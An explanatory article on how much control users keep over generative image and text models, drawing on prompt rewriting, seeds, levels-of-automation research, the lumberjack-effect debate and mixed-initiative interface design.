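# How much control users keep over generative models under different interaction designs

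## What control over a generative model means

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to an input. The most familiar kind is chatbots such as ChatGPT, but there are also image generators such as Midjourney. Most people direct these programs by typing a prompt, which is a request in ordinary language. Some products add sliders or suggestions to choose from, or let users paint over the part of a picture they want redone. An agent is a generative model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little instruction between steps.

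A steering mechanism is the specific input through which a user directs a model, such as a text box or a slider. Interaction design is a broader term that covers all the ways a product lets users influence the model and see the effect.

"Control" over a generative model can mean several things, including how much of the work the user does, whether she gets the result she wanted, and how much she influences it. A user can have one kind of control without another. She might do most of the work on a picture and never get the one she wanted, or get it at once without having influenced it.

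### From request to output

Suppose a volunteer needs a poster for her choir's winter concert. She wants an upright sheet showing a dark street with one lit window, with the words "Winter Concert, 12 December" across the top and no other writing. She types "poster for a winter concert, dark street, one lit window" into an image generator. Her prompt leaves out the format, the lettering and nearly everything else a picture needs, such as where the window sits and whether anyone is in the street.

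Settings determine some of what a prompt leaves unspecified. According to Ideogram's *Image Settings*, the shape, background and number of images are set to "Auto" by default in the company's 4.5 image model. Auto produces four images and lets the model choose their shape, although Ideogram lists 2:3 as a common shape for posters.

Many products also rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. Ideogram's Magic Prompt is on by default, and in the company's example it added frosting, sprinkles and a rustic, sunlit background to a request for a cupcake and strawberries. OpenAI uses a language model to rewrite prompts. Its sample request is for a gray tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves open who wears the scarf. The revised prompt gives the scarf to the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a heartwarming style. Rewrites of the same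 prompt can also differ. In Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a single request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes produces two long prompts, one with a tuxedo and one with a black jacket.

Ideogram and Google Cloud disagree about how prompt rewriting affects control. Ideogram tells users to turn it off when they want the model to follow their exact words, while Google Cloud cautions that turning it off may affect how well the image matches the prompt. Neither company provides measurements, and each could be right about its own models.

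Chance also affects the output. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. The seed is a number that fixes the random part, so the same prompt and seed should give the same output. According to Midjourney's help article *Seeds*, seeds range from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and each run gets a new random seed unless the user sets one. One prompt can therefore have about four billion starting points. In practice, repetition is only approximate. Midjourney advises users not to rely on a seed from one session to the next, and even an identical seed does not guarantee an identical result, according to *Reproducibility*, a guide to Hugging Face's open-source library for diffusion models.

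If the volunteer holds the seed fixed and changes one word of the prompt, she can see roughly what the word did. But she can't use the seed to request a detail such as "one lit window", because no number means that. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about ordinary use: a model may be able to generate the image a user wants, but the user typically will not know which seed would yield it.

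The model supplies the details that a prompt leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* includes a prompt for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. The prompt doesn't mention a trophy, a banner or any lettering. OpenAI ran it at three levels of a setting that controls how much the model plans before drawing. The model put a crown on the trophy at the lowest level and a laurel wreath on it at the middle level. Both images had a large banner in front of the team. At the highest level, the banner was in the stands.

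In symbols, the finished poster is

$x = G(R(p), s, d)$

where $p$ is what the volunteer typed, $R$ the rewriting, $s$ the seed, $d$ the settings and $G$ the model. She wrote $p$. Unless she goes looking for the other controls, the product supplies everything else.

### Four meanings of control

Control can mean who does which part of the work. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) lists decisions that a software controller can take over when it directs the making of an image: revising the prompt, building the layout, choosing the model, selecting reference pictures, editing, checking the result and deciding when to stop. The volunteer could make any of these decisions herself, or leave them all to the software. Counting the decisions she makes doesn't fully measure her control, since the choice of headline matters more to her than the choice of model.

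Control can also mean reach, the user's ability to get the output she wants. The poster she wants may be outside the producible set, which is all the outputs a given model can generate, or she may be unable to find a prompt that produces it. Steerability, the term Vafa and colleagues use, concerns the second problem. It is how well a user with a specific goal can guide a model to an output that meets it. The starting point can matter too. If her first attempt shows a crowded street, further instructions may not remove the people. *GenCtrl* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the problem, criticizes existing methods for assuming that the desired output is reachable from any starting state, and argues that developers should test this.

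A control's appearance is a poor guide to how much it can change. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) distinguishes what the user touches, what changes inside the model, and the rule that connects the two. Two sliders can look alike while one shifts a description of style and the other alters the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Moving a slider by the same amount can also change the picture by very different amounts.

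*Oversight.* Here the question is whether the user can notice what she does not want and stop it. Engineers would recognize a feedback loop. *Controllable AI* (2026), which applies control theory to generative models, writes it as

$c_{n+1} = \psi(c_n, a_n, \iota_n)$

where $c_n$ is the context so far, $a_n$ the model's latest output and $\iota_n$ the user's intervention, all of which feed into the next context. The loop works only if the user can see $a_n$ and her intervention arrives in time. With a poster, most of what matters is on the screen, though a wrong date can still slip past. The rewritten prompt is harder to inspect. OpenAI returns it to the developer along with the picture, while Google Cloud's programming interface returns it only when the original was under 30 words. And if an agent has already sent the poster to a printer, noticing the wrong date comes too late.

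*Felt control* is the user's feeling of causing an outcome through their own action, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Users can have this feeling when they had no effect on the outcome, or lack it when they did affect it. If the volunteer changes "dark street" to "night street" and gets a much better poster, she will probably credit her wording, although the new seed may have caused the whole improvement.

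### Hard cases

The four meanings of control are hard to distinguish in ordinary use, so it helps to look at extreme designs that give users control in one sense but not in another. The table's entries for felt control are expectations, because a design alone does not determine how much control its user feels.

| Case | Division of work | Reach | Oversight | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible output, which happens to be the wanted one | Fails | Holds for one goal only | Partial: the user can discard the output | Possible, but mistaken |
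| A system that guesses the wish before the user speaks | Fails | Holds only while the guess is right | Depends on whether the system waits for approval | Unlikely |
| Endless random retries | Mostly fails: the user only judges and stops | Holds if the model can produce the output, at a cost in tries | Holds | Likely |
| A veto and nothing else | Mostly fails: the user only judges | Fails, unless new proposals keep coming | Holds | Partial |

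Suppose a model can generate only one image, which happens to be the volunteer's poster, correct down to the date. Vafa and colleagues observe that a model with only one output is perfectly steerable in their sense, because every user gets the best it can produce. They count its limitation as low producibility, which is why they insist on measuring both producibility and steerability. Their approach is sound, but a high steerability score alone would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of control.

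Control over a generative model requires the output to change when the user's goal changes. Suppose a volunteer is satisfied with a generated concert poster, but the concert then moves to 13 December. If she types a different prompt and gets the same poster with the old date, she was never in control, even though the first poster satisfied her. Random changes are not enough, since a new seed alters the poster on every run regardless of what she wants. The poster has to move toward her new goal, and it should stay the same when her goal does.

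**A system that predicts the user's goal.** Now suppose the software has access to the volunteer's calendar and her old posters, and produces the right design before she types anything. It is harder to judge whether she has control here, because the output does follow her goal. If the concert moves, the calendar changes and so does the poster. But she has done nothing to direct it. The software predicts what she wants, and she has no way to correct a wrong prediction. For example, she might want a comic poster this year when nothing in her records suggests it.

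*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that write software, between task alignment, which concerns what the user means, and steerability, which concerns "what the system does next" when the user intervenes. A system can be excellent at task alignment and still be hard to steer. The requirement should therefore also say that the output must change with the goal *through something the user does*.

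Good human assistants often anticipate their employers' wishes, and few employers feel they have lost control as a result. Employers keep control because they can say "no, do it this way" and the assistant will. Anticipation is valuable because it saves them the trouble of correcting the assistant. This is a fair defense of defaults and prompt rewriting, as long as the user can see and override them.

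The volunteer could also keep her prompt, rerun the model with a new seed each time, and stop when she likes the result. Someone with a different goal would have stopped at a different picture, so the result depends on what the user wants and on something she does, which meets the requirement. But she affects the result only by choosing among outputs, and finding an acceptable one can take many runs. If a fraction $q$ of runs gives an acceptable poster, she needs $1/q$ runs on average. Suppose half of all runs put the window in the right place, half get the lettering right, and half leave the street empty. If these are independent, one run in eight does all three. With ten such demands, it is one in 1,024. If the model cannot produce her poster at all, no number of retries will be enough.

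A copyright dispute over an AI-generated image raises the question of how much control prompting gives a user. In 2022, Jason Allen won first place in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney and then edited. He applied for copyright and said he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). The Copyright Office refused to register the work. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) later set out the Office's general view that copyright can protect the output of generative AI only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements, and that merely providing prompts does not qualify. The Office likens revising and resubmitting a prompt to "re-rolling the dice", as quoted in Copyright Alliance's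 *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. In a January 2026 court brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) described Allen as having selected his favorite from an array of generated images. Allen argues that the Office applied the wrong legal standard and has asked a federal court to overturn the refusal. His request was still pending when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) in July.

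The Copyright Office's test is based on who determined what is in the picture. By that standard, Allen's 624 attempts may be weak evidence of control if the model did the drawing every time. They are stronger evidence if control means reach, the user's ability to get an image they want, since Allen ended up with one he was willing to enter in a competition. The first standard matters in copyright law for reasons specific to that field, but a product designer might care more about the second.

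Allen's attempts were also not purely random, because he revised his prompts along the way. If they had been, 624 tries would have had only about a 46 percent chance of producing a picture that occurs once in a thousand. Vafa and colleagues distinguish a user who has learned how the model responds from one who varies the wording and hopes for a better result. Their final pictures may be equally good, but when the goal changes, only the first user has learned something she can apply to the next poster.

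In the last design, the volunteer has only a veto. The software proposes a poster, and she can only refuse it. Her oversight is as strong as it can be if she examines each proposal properly and nothing happens before she answers. Her reach depends on what follows a refusal. If the software keeps drawing new posters at random, she is back to endless retries. If it makes one proposal and stops, she can choose only between that poster and none, so two volunteers who want quite different posters will both refuse and get nothing. A refusal doesn't indicate what should replace the rejected poster. If the product lets her add a reason, such as "wrong date", she has a prompt again.

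## Levels of automation: how work is divided between person and machine

Long before generative models existed, engineers divided work between people and machines in cockpits, power stations and other safety-critical settings. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, describe that division mainly with a ten-level scale from 1978 and a set of four stages from 2000. They have also run experiments for several decades on how automating more of a task affects people.

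### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the scale at MIT for undersea teleoperators, machines that a person controls from a distance. It ranks the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. The right-hand column below applies each level to an imaginary program that lays out posters.

| Level | What the computer does | A poster program at this level |
|---|---|---|
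| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | Provides a blank page and drawing tools |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every layout it has |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows four layouts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Shows one layout |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Applies the layout after a click |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Applies the layout in ten seconds unless the user cancels |
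| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Applies the layout and reports the change |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Keeps a log that the user can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Reports only the changes it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Designs and prints the poster without a word |

Levels 2 to 4 of the scale differ in how many options the person gets, levels 5 and 6 in whether the machine needs permission to act, and the higher levels mostly in how much the person learns afterward. Prompt rewriting shows why this last difference matters. OpenAI's image service is at level 7 because it returns the rewritten prompt with the picture. Google Cloud's is closer to level 9 because it returns the rewritten prompt only when the original is short, so a rule in the software determines whether the developer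 finds out.

The scale treats a task as one decision, but most tasks have several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, one machine might flag abnormal symptoms, a second might combine them into a diagnosis, a third might recommend a treatment and an infusion pump might deliver it. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a physician.

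### Degree of automation

Researchers combine stages and levels into a single idea, the degree of automation: how much of a task a machine does, counting both the stages it covers and its authority within each. A higher level means more automation, and so does a later stage. If $s$ is the latest stage a system automates and $\ell$ its level there, system B has a higher degree than system A when

$s_B \ge s_A$ and $\ell_B \ge \ell_A$

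and at least one of the two is strictly greater. This is only an ordering. It ranks some systems above others without saying by how much, and some pairs have no rank at all.

If each stage has three levels, a program that makes a diagnosis entirely by itself and stops there is at stage 2, level 3, and one that mainly lists possible treatments is at stage 3, level 1. Ranking them requires knowing how many levels one stage is worth. If that number is $w$, the first program scores $2w + 3$ and the second $3w + 1$, so the second is more automated only if $w$ is greater than 2. Nobody has measured $w$, and it may not be measurable.

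Airlines have met the same problem in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a report by a US aviation working group on airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation. Pilots can use the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle separately or in combination, and many of the combinations have no natural order. After some experience, several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. The car industry has kept its own levels for self-driving, but they leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

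Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, also had trouble classifying automation by level. Their conference slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, return to six scenarios from a 1998 simulator experiment. Experts had sorted the scenarios by how automated they were, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce that sorting from records of which automatic devices had acted, for how long, and how often operators had stepped in by hand. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

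### Where generative tools fit

Autocomplete fits the stages well. The program reads the words already on the page, works out what is likely to follow and proposes a continuation. It inserts the continuation if the writer presses a key, which is level 5. She sees each proposal before it changes her text and can refuse it by continuing to type.

A chat prompt is harder to place. Suppose the choir volunteer asks a chatbot to write an announcement of the concert. If the action is writing the text, the chatbot is at level 7, since it writes first and shows her afterward. If the action is sending the announcement to the choir's mailing list, the chatbot is at level 4, since it has only made a suggestion. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference matters a good deal once the software can also send the message, as an agent can. (Researchers have drawn up separate autonomy scales for agents.)

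Two people using the same product at the same level of automation can also do very different shares of the work, depending on what they type. The prompt "Write an announcement" leaves nearly every choice to the model, while a 600-word prompt that specifies the order and content of each sentence leaves it little more than the phrasing.

A one-click image generator fully automates the last two stages. It selects the composition and draws it, often in a single process that gives the user no chance to approve the composition first. Some newer models produce a plan before the image, so a product could in principle show the user that plan.

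The first stage, gathering information, fits worst. In a power station, it means reading pressures and temperatures. For a poster, the most important information is what the volunteer wants, and she may not have made up her mind. A generator that asked her three questions before drawing would gather more information, and so count as more automated, than one that drew at once. Yet she would have more say in the result. The taxonomy comes from settings where everyone already agrees on the goal, such as keeping a reactor cool or two aircraft apart, and it has no stage for finding out what the goal is.

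### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, when operators in many plants were already supervising automatic controls. She used "irony" to mean a solution that expands a problem instead of solving it, according to *The ironies of human factors* (2024).

Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, she argued, but they leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Because the machine handles ordinary operation, operators get little practice, and then have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. They therefore need more training than before, although the machine seems to have made their job easier. It is also ironic that a company installs automatic control because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then asks the operator to check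 that it is working properly.

Later researchers connected this problem to situation awareness, a person's grasp of what a system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. A pilot with good situation awareness knows her altitude, recognizes when it is too low for the terrain ahead, and can tell how soon she must climb. The standard way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator about the current state. Researchers also infer poor awareness from mistakes, such as following bad advice without noticing that anything is wrong.

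If automation leaves people with less to do, they may pay less attention and lose track of the system. They would then perform well while the machine works and badly when it stops. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

### Eighteen experiments on the trade-off

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covered 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, mostly with students working in simulators.

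Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. Then they ranked the same conditions by result, and gave two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree:

$\tau = \dfrac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n - t_1)(n - t_2)}}$

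Here $C$ is the number of pairs of conditions ordered the same way in both rankings, $D$ is the number ordered in opposite ways, $n$ is the total number of pairs, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings. A value of 1 means that results always rose with automation, and a value of −1 means that they always fell.

Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest while the other two are tied. In two of the three pairs, more automation goes with better performance, and the third pair is a tie, so tau is $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2}$, or .816. Several of the 18 experiments have this value. Tau does not measure the size of an effect. In an experiment with two conditions, a tiny but significant improvement and an enormous one both count as 1, and a real effect that a small experiment failed to detect counts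 as 0.

The team averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

People with more automation did better as long as it worked, and the evidence for this is strong. When it failed and they had to do the task by hand again, they tended to do worse. Five of the nine experiments showed this tendency. More automation also tended to reduce situation awareness, but that result is only just significant at the .05 level, with five experiments showing a loss, four no change and two an improvement.

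The reported figure for workload falls just short of the significance threshold, and the evidence is probably weaker than reported. The team's t-value of −1.284 from 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about .11. In two of the experiments, automation made the work feel considerably harder.

The finding most relevant to design comes from six experiments that compared second-stage machines, which only helped people understand a situation, with third-stage machines, which also helped choose what to do. The average tau for routine performance rose to .68, and the average for performance after a failure dropped to −.90. The team concluded that harm is most likely once the machine begins to select actions. Their explanation is that choosing an action makes people think through the situation, and they remember what they work out themselves better than what they are told. When the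 machine chooses for them, they therefore have less knowledge of the situation to use if it stops working.

They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. They doubted the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a failure.

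The boundary is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than −.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and their taus were −.816 and −1. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis, had helped run both. That is no reason to distrust the experiments, but two results from one group are not enough to establish a general rule.

### The dispute over nuclear operators

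Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the findings applied to experts. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. The taus for routine performance in the four experiments were −.816, 0, 0 and 1, and so showed no consistent pattern. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of them found any effect on it.

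In their own small 2002 experiment on nuclear control rooms, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers working alone, so the results are weak evidence about real crews.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports in full a second experiment, in which licensed operating crews worked in a complete simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerized procedure, which ran at four degrees of automation from manual upward. During the test, one relief valve stuck open, and the crews were expected to close a second valve to block it. They also had to deal with further faults while the first valve was still stuck. More automation did not make the crews slower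 or less successful, or change their workload. It increased their situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections.

- **What failed.** The valve broke, but the computerized procedure kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose the help they were relying on, and help that keeps working could well make it easier to handle a broken valve.
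- **The awareness measure.** After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- **The operators' own opinions.** Crews reported more trouble cooperating with the system and staying in the loop as automation increased. This fits the lumberjack effect, and the researchers gave it little weight.
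- **Sample size.** There were only eight crews.
- **Routine performance.** The experiment did not measure it, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept their skeptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To address sample size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series, raising the statistical power to .94 by their calculation. They still found no sign of an effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They also complained of a double standard, because the meta-analysis had included indirect measures of situation awareness, such as mistakes.

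Sample size was a fair worry about the original analysis. With eight crews each serving as its own comparison, a simple test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The extra data largely address this worry, but they can't address the objection to the awareness measure. That objection seems right, because knowing afterward which readings mattered is different from knowing at the time what they showed. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence against a large penalty for these crews on this task, but poor evidence that automation made them more aware.

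The argument over the valve turned into one about what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson took up the question again, using three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. In some of the worst accidents, the automation did what its designers intended, but with bad data. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, agrees that the definition should include such cases. Her example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where a sensor failed and Boeing had not drawn enough attention to new automation that relied on it.

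### A test with 204 students

A newer experiment avoids several of these problems, though it also relies on students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. Aircraft sometimes came into conflict, which meant they would pass too close to each other unless someone intervened. Half the students had a tool that highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths and left them to judge which pairs were really in danger. The other half had a tool that resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the aircraft higher. The experiment therefore compares automation that analyzes with automation that acts.

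Each tool handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. This time the tool itself failed, a test Wickens and colleagues had asked for. Students with the more automated tool took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual convention. They resolved about as many of these conflicts as the others did (p = .14), so the harm was mainly delay. They also trusted their tool much more. Students with the less automated tool more often intervened against aircraft that were not going to conflict.

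The study did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether lost awareness caused the delay. Students reported their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. They were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue had risen above their own average, and more likely to catch it when their trust had. The trust result seems at odds with an earlier experiment by the same group, in which rising trust was associated with slower responses to a missed conflict.

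The evidence supports a moderate version of the lumberjack effect for novices in simulators. It is still unclear whether trained crews avoid it. A penalty of half a standard deviation is much harder to detect in eight crews than in 204 students, so the two experiments may conflict less than they appear to in the debate about them.

### What carries over to generative tools

All these experiments depend on the experimenter knowing whether the machine has failed, for example whether the valve is stuck. Some failures of generative tools are just as clear, such as a poster with the wrong date. More often the output simply isn't what the user wanted. The volunteer asked for a dark street and got a handsome one that looks too much like Paris, though another user might have been delighted with it. An experimenter could score the result only by finding out beforehand what the volunteer had in mind.

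This undermines the distinction between routine performance and performance after a failure, which the trade-off depends on. Image generators often produce near misses. The students in the air traffic experiment met six failures in 90 minutes, far more than a real controller would expect from such a tool. Someone making a poster may reject six pictures in five minutes. She is unlikely to assume that the machine always gets it right, but she may still stop checking the things it usually gets right, such as spelling.

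Some users of generative models also cannot return to manual work. A controller whose tool fails can resolve the conflict by hand, as she did before the tool arrived. The volunteer can't paint, so her fallback is another prompt. Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies to people who once had the skill, such as a journalist who now has a chatbot draft her articles. It applies differently to people who never learned it, because they supervise work they could not do and may not be able to judge.

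Time pressure differs too. Twelve seconds matter when two aircraft are converging, but very little when a draft is on a screen, unless the software is allowed to send it.

For these reasons, the taus are not a sound basis for predicting how users of generative tools will perform. The boundary between analyzing and choosing is more useful, though only as a hypothesis. A chatbot that lists the weak points in a letter leaves the writer to decide what to change. One that returns a rewritten letter has made those decisions, and she has to infer them from the new text. If the human factors explanation is right, she should know her own letter less well in the second case and be slower to notice if its meaning has changed. Researchers could easily test this by taking the chatbots away after an hour and asking users of each kind to defend or revise what they have written.

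The problem of monitoring probably carries over most directly to generative models. A user asks a chatbot to summarize a long contract because she doesn't want to read it, but she would have to read it to check the summary properly. Bainbridge described the same problem in people watching automatic controls.

Cooke describes an experiment that resembles chatbot use more closely than the others do. Teams of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. One member was presented as an AI but was played by a person working for the researchers. Sometimes a display failed, and the two real participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. At other times the "AI" misunderstood a teammate's request. Only repeating the request over and over ever worked, and many teams gave up and moved on to the next target without a photograph.

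Some participants thought the misunderstandings must be their own fault, because they expected an artificial intelligence to know the task better than they did. Users who blame their own prompts for a bad picture make a similar assumption. They have little reason to complain to the company that made the image generator, so the company would hear about only some of the generator's failures.

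## Mixed initiative: who acts, and when

A level of automation sets in advance what the person does and what the system does. In everyday software, this division can change from moment to moment. A word processor may make no suggestions for ten minutes and then offer to finish the writer's sentence. Designers call this mixed initiative because either the person or the system may take the next step. The hard part is deciding when the system should act.

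### The 1997 debate

In 1997 two computer scientists publicly debated whether software should take the initiative. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at objects on the screen, see the effect at once and can reverse it. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf without waiting for a command. Those agents were far simpler than today's, which run on generative models.

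In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Shneiderman argued that users who can see what each action does can predict the system and will take responsibility for the result. He gave the example of FilmFinder, which plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity and let people narrow the selection with sliders. He feared that talk of intelligent agents would blur who was to blame when something went wrong. Maes argued that people had too many tasks, and the web was too disordered, for anyone to do everything by hand. She said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. One of her examples was Kasbah, a marketplace where a user could tell an agent to sell a secondhand CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9.

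They agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", provided that what the user sees stays predictable. As Maes pointed out, they still disagreed partly because he designed for professionals with well-organized data, while she designed for casual users of the web. She had also deliberately chosen tasks where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm. Neither offered a way to decide whether the software should act in a particular task.

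### A rule for acting, asking and waiting

Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research took up the same debate in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which lists twelve principles for combining the two approaches. His test case was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

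Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal $G$, given the evidence so far. Each choice has one utility if she has the goal and another if she doesn't. The expected utility of acting, $A$, is

$eu(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$

and the formulas for asking and for waiting, $W$, have the same form. If acting and waiting are the only choices, the system should act when $p$ is above

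$p^* = \dfrac{u(W,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(W,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(W,G)]}$

The numerator is the harm of an unwanted action, and the second bracket in the denominator is the benefit of a wanted one. The threshold is one half when harm and benefit are equal, and rises to three quarters when the harm is three times the benefit.

Asking adds a third line to the graph. The utilities below are invented for illustration.

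| Choice | Goal present | Goal absent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | $0.7 + 0.1p$ |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 | $1 - 0.6p$ |

Waiting and asking are equally good when $1 - 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p$, which gives $p = 3/7$, or about 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when $0.7 + 0.1p = p$, which gives $p = 7/9$, or about 0.78. So the system should wait when $p$ is below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. If it could not ask, it would switch from waiting to acting at 0.625.

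An easy undo makes unwanted actions less harmful. If it raises the utility of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the upper threshold drops from 0.78 to 0.5, and the system should ask only when $p$ is between 0.43 and 0.5. Once that utility passes 0.55, asking is never the best choice. At 0.6, for example, the system should act whenever $p$ is above 0.4. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, raise the upper threshold instead. If an unwanted action has a utility of −1, the system should act only when $p$ is above 0.89.

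This is a good argument for undo buttons, but it holds only when the user notices the unwanted change. If a writing assistant alters a date in the choir volunteer's announcement without pointing it out, the undo button is of little use to her.

Asking users first can also make an assistant less useful. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant for daily life, participants found rival systems less useful when those systems asked whether they needed help instead of giving them information. An agent that requests approval before each step has the same drawback.

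LookOut had ways to make its mistakes less disruptive. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. It also waited longer to offer help when a message was longer, based on Horvitz's measurements of how long people read before they turned to their calendars.

### Who sets the thresholds

Whoever chooses the utilities determines how often the software acts. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. They could also let it keep learning from their behavior. Human factors researchers call automation adjustable if the user changes how much it does, and adaptive if it changes that by itself, for example by taking over tasks when it detects that the user is overloaded.

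Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who had helped devise the four stages of automation, argued for adjustable automation in a 2007 paper on delegation interfaces. The user delegates work as a supervisor does to a capable subordinate. She can state only a goal, add constraints, or spell out a full plan, and can change how much she specifies from one task to the next. They modeled this on a sports team's playbook, in which the captain calls a play by name and the players fill in the details.

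A prompt already allows something like this, since the user can make it as brief or as detailed as they like. But a playbook also depends on a shared vocabulary, so the captain knows roughly what will happen when she calls a play. A text box comes with no such vocabulary, so the volunteer has to try "festive" to find out what the model does with it.

Adjustable automation takes the user's time and attention, and this burden is greatest when she is busy and most needs help. But she knows that the system's behavior has changed, because she changed it. Adaptive automation saves her this work but may surprise her. Miller and Parasuraman thought the extra work was often worth the predictability.

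Writers in one recent study readily made such adjustments. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a text editor for a week and let them create their own AI helpers. Users described each helper's role, the events that might prompt it, such as a pause or a finished sentence, and when its help would be relevant. One helper, for example, suggested evidence when the writer paused after an unsupported claim. Participants planned for difficulties they expected, but they still ignored many of the suggestions to avoid losing their flow. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether user-created helpers interrupt less than ready-made ones.

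In "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence" (2020), Shneiderman later argued more broadly that good designs can combine high automation with high human control. He put the two on separate axes instead of a single scale on which more automation means less control. One of his examples is the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture and decides when to take it.

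The claim holds when a task divides into decisions the user cares about and decisions she would happily give up. On a single decision, such as where to focus, either the camera's choice or the photographer's has to prevail. An override lets the photographer's choice prevail, but only if she understands what the camera is doing. Shneiderman saw this in 1997, when Maes suggested during their debate that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using the camera to photograph the event, and most of his pictures came out blurred because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the center of the frame.

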